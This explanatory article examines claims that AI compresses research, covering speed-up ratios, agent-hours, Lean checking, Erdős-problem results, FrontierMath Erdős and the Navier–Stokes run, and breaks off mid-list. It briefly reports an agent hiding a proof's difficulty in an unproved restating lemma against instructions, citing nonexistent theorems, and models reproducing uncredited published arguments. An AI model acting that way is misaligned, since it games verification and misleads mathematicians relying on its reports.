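# How fast AI does scientific and mathematical work: the evidence behind claims of lifetimes compressed into hours, and what adding more agents changes

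## What is being claimed, and how a speed-up is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some scientific and mathematical work far faster than people can. Most of the systems that do this are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs. Companies increasingly run these models as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools and deciding its own next steps toward a goal. Thousands of agents can work on a question at once. The best-known case is Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that says its agents resolved the problem in September 2026, about 88 hours after the first of them started.

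Company heads were making much broader claims well before that, saying that AI compresses decades or centuries of research into years, months or days. Whether such a claim is true, or even means much, depends on what somebody timed and what they compared it with.

### The claims and who made them

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years" (quoted in Manton 2024, *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*). The 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists, a condition that people who repeat the prediction tend to drop. By powerful AI, Amodei means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years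 of progress in one year.

Kevin Weil, then head of OpenAI's science division, had a shorter version of the claim that covers all of science. The division's ambition is to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", according to the page for a December 2025 event, OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). Weil repeated the figure at Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February 2026, and Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, called it an extraordinary claim. But Weil stated it conditionally. In the transcript of the talk, *Enterprise & AI* (2026), he asks the audience to imagine what would follow if AI let us "do the next 25 years of science in the next five years instead". As evidence, he pointed to a series of mathematical problems that an OpenAI model had helped to solve that January. Buntz added that the mathematician Terence Tao had described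 them as "lowest hanging fruit".

A headline writer seems to have coined the phrase "compressing centuries of scientific discovery into moments", which is usually attributed to James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. It comes from Business Today's *James Manyika Tells How AI Is Compressing Centuries Of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a video item of 22 January from the Davos meeting, whose full headline ends with "Into Moments". *Can India Shape The World's AI Future?* (Zarabi, 2026), the outlet's other summary of its Davos interview, lists Manyika's examples but doesn't include the phrase. Manyika's own claims are nearly as strong. In *A new era of discovery*, a speech he gave in London in late 2024, he said that "in some areas of science" AI can shrink "hundreds or even thousands of years of research" to a few years at most, and sometimes to days. In *James Manyika*, an interview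 with Scientific American, he doesn't limit the claim to some areas, and says scientists "condense hundreds of years of research into months or even days".

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", again in a conditional sentence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) does mention "tasks that would take a person centuries", but in a sentence admitting that the company does not know how to think about systems that could do them. *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, gathers several such predictions. It accepts their direction but is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size.

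### One problem, one task, one field

Discussions of these statements often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

A problem claim is a claim that AI solved one particular problem in a short time, such as Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. These claims are the easiest to check, since there is an answer to examine and usually a clear start and finish. They are also the easiest to cherry-pick, because people write about the problems AI solved and leave out the ones it didn't.

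A task claim is a claim that a researcher finishes some part of the job faster. Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, described one at the December event that OpenAI hosted. Working with a model on how a burn wave spreads through fusion fuel, Spears got from an idea to a starting point for the laboratory's large simulation codes in a few hours, which he said "should have taken me months". The model's first plot was noise, and Spears had to point this out. Buntz mentions that Anthropic's software reportedly cut the drafting of clinical study reports at the drug company Novo Nordisk from over ten weeks to ten minutes. That makes the drafting thousands of times faster, but the trial that the report describes takes as long as it did before. The gain that scientists report for their work as a whole is far smaller. According to Altman, they say they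 are two or three times more productive.

OpenAI made a broader claim about tasks in September 2026, when it announced that it had an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A field claim is a claim that a whole discipline's discoveries arrive sooner. Amodei, Weil and Manyika all made such claims, which can't be timed directly. Testing one requires a measure of progress and an estimate of how much progress people would have made without AI. Task claims don't automatically add up to a field claim. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* notes that the yearly number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any available measure, stayed constant or slowed. The essay compares using AI to produce papers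 faster to adding lanes to a highway where a toll booth causes the jam. Its forecast that AI will probably make matters worse is based on this history and is contestable, but the history is enough to show that the number of papers a field publishes is not a reliable measure of how fast it progresses.

A field could also speed up a good deal without any claim of a spectacular speed-up on a single problem. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that more agents allow work on many research questions in parallel, whether or not they can solve any one problem faster.

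### The speed-up ratio

The speed-up ratio is the time people need for a piece of work divided by the time AI needs for the same work. Most of the difficulty is in the human time, or human baseline, which can be the years a problem went unsolved, the hours people actually worked on it, or an expert's estimate of the hours people would need.

If a problem stood open for 50 years, mathematicians spent 4,000 hours on it in that time, and an AI then solved it in 10 hours, the speed-up can be calculated in two ways. Fifty years is about 438,000 hours, so the ratio is about 44,000 by time open and 400 by hours worked. Both calculations are correct, but the first figure is about 110 times the second because it includes nights, weekends, and years when nobody was working on the problem.

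Now suppose that the AI was really 100 agents working in parallel. The elapsed time, from start to finish, is still 10 hours, but the agents used 1,000 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Dividing the 4,000 hours of human work by 1,000 agent-hours gives a ratio of only 4. Suppose too that the company had made 50 earlier runs of the same size at the same problem, and all of them failed. The 51 runs used 51,000 agent-hours in total, which lowers the ratio to about 0.08. The agents then worked almost 13 times as many hours as the people did.

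| What counts as the AI's time | Hours | Ratio by years open | Ratio by hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time of the successful run | 10 | about 44,000 | 400 |
| Agent-hours of the successful run | 1,000 | about 440 | 4 |
| Agent-hours including 50 failed runs | 51,000 | about 9 | about 0.08 |

Some cells in this table compare unlike things. Years open is calendar time and should be compared with elapsed time, while hours worked is labour and should be compared with agent-hours. The agent-hours should include the failed runs, because nearly all of the 4,000 human hours went into failed attempts too. Somebody waiting for the answer cares about elapsed time, which was still 10 hours if the 50 failures ran at the same time as the success. Somebody paying for the computers, or wondering whether the machine is more efficient than a human mathematician, needs the bottom row.

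One real case has nearly all the numbers needed to calculate a speed-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* recounts how Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor who now works at OpenAI, solved a problem in optimization theory with ChatGPT in 12 hours over three evenings. The problem had been open for 42 years, which gives a ratio of about 31,000. Ryu had earlier spent more than 40 hours on it without AI and made no progress. Comparing that time with the 12 hours gives a ratio above 3, but the true ratio can't be known because he never finished the unaided attempt. Ryu also worked through the 12 hours himself, steering the model and catching its errors, and he could draw on whatever he had learned in the first 40.

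Estimates are the weakest baseline and the most common one outside mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI and two partners set thousands of agents to analyse data on mouse brain cells, with each agent taking one genetic change. The agents finished in 32 minutes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* compares this with the team's estimate that the same review by hand could take months to a year. If it took a working year of 2,000 hours, the agents were about 3,750 times faster. But if 2,000 agents ran for the full 32 minutes, they used over 1,000 agent-hours, and the ratio of human hours to agent-hours is a little under 2. The human figure is the team's guess, as no one did the review by hand. The 32 minutes also exclude the experiments that produced the data.

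A speed-up figure also assumes that the AI did "the same work" as people would have done. Manyika's leading example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins in about a year. If each structure took a researcher one month, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be about 17 million years of labour. But no one would have worked through 200 million proteins by hand, and AlphaFold predicted the structures rather than measuring them. Manyika acknowledges this kind of difference in a similar case. A sister system classified almost 90% of 71 million possible small genetic variants as likely harmful or likely harmless, while human experts had confirmed only 0.1%, "albeit in more detail".

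### Agent-hours, tokens and missing failures

Companies rarely publish agent-hours, but readers can sometimes work them out. Before the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In roughly two days, the agents worked about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent-hour is a rough unit, since models run at different speeds and an agent may spend much of an hour waiting for a program to finish.

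Tokens are a firmer measure. A token is the unit of text that models read and write and that providers charge for, and it is about three quarters of an English word. Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of approximately 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, or nearly 100 billion words. Token counts track computing cost fairly well, but they can't be used directly in a speed-up ratio because they have no human equivalent.

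Some published figures look like speed-ups but measure something else. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much the staff use agents, and the research could be going four times faster, or hardly faster at all, at the same ratio.

Failures are the hardest part to find data on, but they are needed to calculate the success rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. In October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had posed to its agents, a success rate of roughly 9%. It has not released data on which problems the agents failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Even so, OpenAI disclosed more than is usual. When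 it published ten results that August, its researcher Noam Brown mentioned that it had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many.

### What a Lean proof certifies

A fast answer is little use if it is wrong, and checking it takes time too. In the Navier–Stokes case the check took another 17 hours, so the elapsed time is 88 hours without the check or 105 with it.

That check used Lean, a programming language and proof checker. First, a person or, often nowadays, an AI translates the statement and its proof into Lean, which mathematicians call formalization. Lean then accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from the axioms, definitions and results it has already checked. A small core program checks every proof in the same way, regardless of its length or whether a person or a machine wrote it. This is a stronger guarantee that the steps are correct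 than any human referee can give.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not be the intended problem. Lean will accept a proof that "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square", because there are no such primes and hence no exceptions. A slip in a definition can turn a hard conjecture into a statement that is true only because it applies to nothing, and the slip may be much harder to spot in a long formalization. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For example, with whole numbers that cannot go below zero, 3 − 5 equals 0. So a mathematician still has to read the final statement and its definitions, and check which axioms the proof relies on, since whoever writes the proof can add one. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

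The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point about the August results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. All ten came with Lean proofs, which did not guarantee that they all proved what they were supposed to, though it looked promising. The October release had machine-checked code for only 127 of its 372 problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the part without Lean proofs, according to Zvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. Three withdrawals are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern is what one would expect. Lean checks do not show whether a result is new or whether anybody needed it.

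### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a task claim is true and well measured. How much faster does the whole project go? The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard answer in the 1960s, for computers with several processors. If f is the share of the original time that the faster method affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then the speed-up S of the whole is

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

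If a project takes 100 weeks and AI makes 60% of it 100 times faster, those 60 weeks shrink to 0.6. The other 40 remain, so the project takes 40.6 weeks and is about 2.5 times faster overall. Even faster AI would hardly help, because the project would still take 40 weeks if the 60 fell to zero. Likewise, if 60% of the work divides perfectly among 100 agents and the rest cannot be divided, the speed-up is again about 2.5 times. Extra agents cannot shorten the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another.

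The formula can also be used in reverse to test the claims about whole fields. Weil's 25 years in 5 is a ratio of 5, so AI would have to speed up work that now takes more than 80% of the total time. For Amodei's ratio of 10, that share rises to more than 90%. Manyika's hundreds of years in months, if taken as 200 years in six months, is a ratio of 400, so at most 0.25% of the original time could stay as it was. This may well be true of predicting protein structures, where nearly all the work is computation, but it is much harder to believe of work in which cells have to grow.

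Amodei gives experiments that have to be done in sequence as a reason to doubt 100 years of progress in one year. But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, and a clever enough researcher, human or AI, may find a way to skip some. Amodei's example is a new laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, which would cut weeks from the 40 that the formula treats as fixed.

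## The Erdős problems: from a mistaken claim in 2025 to tests with fixed lists in 2026

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for an experiment, so a large speed-up from AI should show early in their field. Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He published more than 1,500 papers and posed problems wherever he went, often offering cash prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars. Some became central to whole fields, while others attracted almost no attention.

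Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting the Erdős problems on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. This is the closest figure to a human rate for the whole list, although some of the 111 were old solutions that had only just been noticed. By August 2026 the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

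### What "open" meant in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. He said the problems had been open for decades, and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". The Decoder reported that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

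On Bloom's site, "open" meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025) describes the label slightly differently, as meaning that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems then listed were marked open. The label did not mean that mathematicians had spent decades trying and failing to prove them.

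GPT-5 found a published solution, so its speed should be compared with the time a specialist would need to find the same paper, perhaps hours or days. If somebody solved a problem in 1985 in a journal that few people read, mathematicians did not spend the next 40 years trying and failing to solve it. A fast literature search is still useful, especially where the papers are scattered and their authors use different words for the same thing. Terence Tao regarded this kind of time-saving as AI's most immediate use in mathematics. Sawhney and Sellke also list existing partial results on ten further problems, and a misprint in the statement of another.

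After October, people continued to mistake retrieved results for new discoveries. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of problem 333. They believed it was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977. This had happened to Barreto once before. Another apparent success, problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

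By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a proof of problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. They had used GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model. Barreto said they had to prompt it as if a problem were easier than it was, because it made little progress when they told it the answer was unknown. Price then pasted each solution into a new chat and asked for a check, repeating this until a solution held up. A second AI system, Aristotle, certified the logic. Price doesn't claim to know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, and relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can. Liu counts problem 728 among the low-hanging fruit, as an open but minor problem that known methods could solve.

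### Aletheia's 700 problems

Google DeepMind approached the list more systematically, using Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English, checks it and revises it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open. An AI checker rejected most of the attempts, and human experts graded 200 of the rest. They judged 63 of these to be correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 solved a literal reading of the problem, which was often trivial.

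The 13 include both new and old proofs, because nobody knew in advance which of the 700 problems were really unsolved. The experts could search the literature for a problem only once they had a correct answer to it, and in some cases they found that answer already in print. The final count changed in February, when a revision reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery. The summary then listed five apparently new solutions and eight old ones, but Quanta Magazine and Liu both report four new ones.

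Thirteen out of 700 is a little under 2%, and four out of 700 is about 0.6%. Neither is a proper success rate for proving theorems, because the first counts finding a paper as a success and the 700 problems probably still include some that somebody has solved. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote, that a claim of new research needs its own search for prior work and its own expert judgement, even if a proof checker has verified the logic.

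Rediscoveries are hard to interpret because the finished proof may look the same whether a model worked it out independently or reproduced a published argument from its training data without indicating the source. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". They conclude that the solved problems had stayed open mainly because they were obscure, not because they were difficult.

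### AlphaProof Nexus and proofs in Lean

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported results from a system that relied much less on human graders. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, whose agents write proofs in Lean. An agent starts with a file that states a theorem and has the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean provisionally accepts "sorry" for any missing step, so the proof is complete when no "sorry" is left. The agent edits the file, Lean checks it and returns an error message, and the agent tries again. In the full system, agents also share a pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by promise, and they can call an older program, AlphaProof, to fill gaps. The search stops if it has found no proof after 3,000 rounds.

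The team ran this on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had by then translated into Lean. It proved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. An AI had translated those conjectures, and the agent had to show that each translated definition produced the right first few terms before attempting the conjecture. Aarhus University, where one of the co-authors works, says the system worked on its own "over hours or days".

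If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total was nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes. The true figure could well be higher, because failed searches run to their limit, while successful ones stop early.

Lean guaranteed that the proofs were correct, but people still had to decide whether the statements proved were the ones Erdős meant. Problems 125 and 741 both mention the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. The agent found proofs for one meaning, the mathematicians then decided that Erdős had meant others, and the agent resolved those too. Bloom later reviewed the nine successes with Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note that the nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which the system settled beyond argument. The most quoted success answered two questions that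 had been open for 56 years. These are two of the three parts of problem 12, which remains open because the third part is unsolved.

When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the original theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other cases it relied on theorems that it described as established in the literature but that did not exist. A tired referee might miss either flaw in a proof written in English, but Lean would not accept such a proof.

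### First Proof

A test can also avoid doubt about whether a problem is still open by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems from their own research, under the name First Proof, and gave anyone a week to solve them with AI. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the eleven, said she and a co-author had needed more than a week to solve hers.

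Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that entrants together solved over half of the problems, "with varying levels of autonomy". Liu reports that a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten attempts were probably right. It had at first thought the same of its attempt at problem 2, until outside mathematicians persuaded it otherwise.

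OpenAI disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand a proof after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training that week and improved as it went. OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten problems in a week. If so, people and AI would take about the same elapsed time, and the saving would be in labour, since the human work would occupy a whole department.

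For a second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

### The unit distance conjecture

Until the spring of 2026, the AI solutions to Erdős problems had mostly come from hobbyists and students using public models, which surprised Bloom. Then on 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's most famous conjectures.

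The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a much finer and carefully chosen spacing gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

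OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The proof didn't give a value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The difference wouldn't be visible in a drawing, because n^1.014 doesn't reach 2n until n is about 3 × 10^21. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and the proof shows that it is false. The true maximum is still unknown. The best known upper limit, roughly n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

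The construction starts from Erdős's grid, which can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used more elaborate number systems, called number fields, whose whole numbers form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. Each coordinate in this space is a point in a plane. Some elements of the lattice, after suitable rescaling, have length exactly 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to any lattice point moves that point by exactly one unit in every coordinate. The construction then keeps only one coordinate of each lattice point in a bounded region, which gives a set of points in the plane. Each such move that stays inside the region gives a pair of these points at unit distance. By known theorems, there are number fields of ever higher dimension whose lattices don't become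 too sparse, and these have enough of the special elements to beat Erdős's bound.

No proof checker was involved at this stage. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to examine the proof, and nine of them published their own shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They trace the crucial ideas to earlier work by number theorists, though letting the dimension grow without limit was new. They found the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in one respect, because an already published result would have simplified it.

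Their opinions of its originality differ. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, "without any hesitation". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced autonomously, but thought the model had been lucky to hit on a case where the experts had missed something. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said that if the mathematicians who gathered to digest the answer had spent the same time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. She also objected that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature, which would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew of them.

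Wood's point matters for the speed-up ratio too. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about this problem, so people must have spent many hours on it. But most of that effort went into trying to prove a false statement, so the 80 years are a poor guide to how long a determined search for a counterexample would have taken. If Wood is right, it might not have taken very long. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, attributed the model's advantage to stamina, saying it can work on unpromising lines for longer than people can "without getting overwhelmed".

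OpenAI's announcement gives no running time for the model. Scientific American reported that the team had put the question to the model two weeks before the article appeared, so the run and the checking together fitted into about two weeks. The problem had been open for eighty years, about 2,000 times as long, and the ratio for the run alone would be larger. Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", after which people used OpenAI's coding tool to improve the writing. That describes a single run but leaves open how many runs there were. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say how many were in it or how many the model failed to solve. It later measured how often its models solved this one problem with different amounts of computing, which doesn't show how they did on the rest of the collection. According to Smithsonian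 Magazine, Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts or computing resources.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the costs and the human help. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős, published on 1 September 2026, to supply this missing information. Bloom chose the problems beforehand, the list is public, and every model gets the same budget and no human guidance.

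Bloom picked the open problems he considered most difficult and interesting, about a tenth of the total, which make up 68 conjectures. He chose only problems whose solution, if a person had produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The choice is personal, as Bloom admits, and leans towards his own interests. He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before the test.

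Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program checked that the proof addressed exactly the stated conjecture, used only Lean's standard axioms, and passed Lean's core checker from scratch. The models had no internet access, but they had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

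Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247.

At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3%, a resolution costs about $10,000 on average, assuming that failed attempts stop at $300. In the test, they did not. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's rates, which were about half as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to between $545 and $572. The researchers corrected the score by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405. The whole run must have cost around $37,000, or a little over $12,000 for each of the three solutions. With only two counted successes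 in 68, the underlying success rate for problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

Epoch AI ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. It resolved five conjectures in all. Three concern graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines called edges.

| Problem | What Erdős asked | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost and working time of each success |
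|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^n? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 (27 hours), $1,384 (84 hours) |
| 74 | Can a graph be extremely close to 2-colourable and still need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 (5 to 19 hours) |
| 126 | Given n numbers, must the sums of pairs have many more than log n different prime factors? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 (8 to 17 hours) |
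| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved the conjectured number | 1 of 3 | $363 (20 hours) |
| 571 | Does every rational growth rate between n and n² occur in a certain family of graph problems? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 (41 hours) |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, and how small the largest number in such a set can be. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, have 16 subsets, all with different sums. In a set of n numbers made by doubling like this, the largest is half of 2^n. Others had found sets in which it is about 22% of 2^n, and Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small. The problem had been open for 95 years and Astra took 27 hours, a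 ratio of about 31,000, though as usual nobody knows how many hours people had spent on it.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, had a surprisingly short solution. A tree is a connected graph without loops, and the conjecture was that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. Astra's proof takes every possible ordering of the graph's points, counts the points joined by an edge to the first one in each ordering, and adds up the counts. If the graph has m edges, the total is exactly 2m(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to order n − 1 points. The proof then shows that if the graph is missing some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than that must contain every tree with k points.

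Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the hardest of the five and that mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier results. Lean has verified that all five proofs are correct, but this doesn't mean that anyone understands them.

The repeat attempts also show that the average of $10,000 per solution, or about 33 attempts, hides large differences between problems. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, at an average of around $160 and $210, while 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed. Most of the difference seems to come from the problem itself, and luck matters mainly for a few in between, like 548 and 571. So $10,000 is a fair estimate of the cost of solving some problem on the list, but not a particular one. Over all its attempts, Epoch AI used more than $220,000 of computing, or $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The later section on adding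 agents compares longer runs with more runs.

The 3% may understate mathematical ability, because the models had to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model that had the idea for such a proof might well have reached its spending limit before finishing the Lean version.

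### Whether Erdős problems flatter AI

Sceptics object that these problems suit AI unusually well. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. The problems are short and precise, and someone else has already chosen them. Litt has written that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them, and none of these tests measures how well AI can find them. Bloom used to criticize people who treated his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI solved needed only small changes to well-known techniques and had been obscure until the site made them popular.

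A fair amount of evidence now counters the charge that the problems AI has solved are obscure. Bloom makes an exception for three that AI solved before his test, including unit distance, because each was famous and the subject of numerous papers. The five that Astra solved already met his standard before it solved them. Work on some of the less famous problems also produced new ideas. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that mathematicians saw glimpses of original thought in AI work on problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers where none divides another. Barreto and Price published the solution with Tao and others. After the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

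The complaint about subject matter was stronger in May than it is now, though AlphaProof Nexus had already settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and others verified it by computer within a day. Liu's list of later results also includes geometry, group theory and, in OpenAI's August and October batches, many other fields. These cases show that AI can solve problems in other fields, but not that it solves them as often, because no one has run a test like Bloom's there, with the problems fixed beforehand and every failure counted.

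Litt's objection about finding the right question still stands. Meanwhile, Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". If others do the same, the remaining problems will stay open with nobody working on them, and their age will be an even worse measure of their difficulty.

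## Navier–Stokes in 88 hours with about 10,000 agents

Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution, so the problem's age is better evidence of difficulty than the age of a typical Erdős problem. OpenAI has disclosed more about this run than companies usually do, including the number of agents, the tokens they used and some of what its staff did during the run. But the 88 hours cover only the last stage of a much longer project in which people did much of the work.

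### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid that has constant density and cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇ · u = 0

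Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means fluid cannot pile up anywhere.

Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change from place to place. This term allows fast motion to produce still faster motion. Viscosity counteracts it by smoothing out differences in speed, and the question is whether this is always enough to keep the speed from growing without limit somewhere in a finite time. Mathematicians call such growth a singularity or blowup. No real fluid can do this. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules,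 so a blowup would mark a point where they stop describing real fluids. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalized sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth.

The answer has little practical use. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao wrote that an answer "would not radically transform" weather or climate modelling, in a thread quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

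Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description for the Clay Institute, which accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: In unlimited space, with no outside force, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth for ever.
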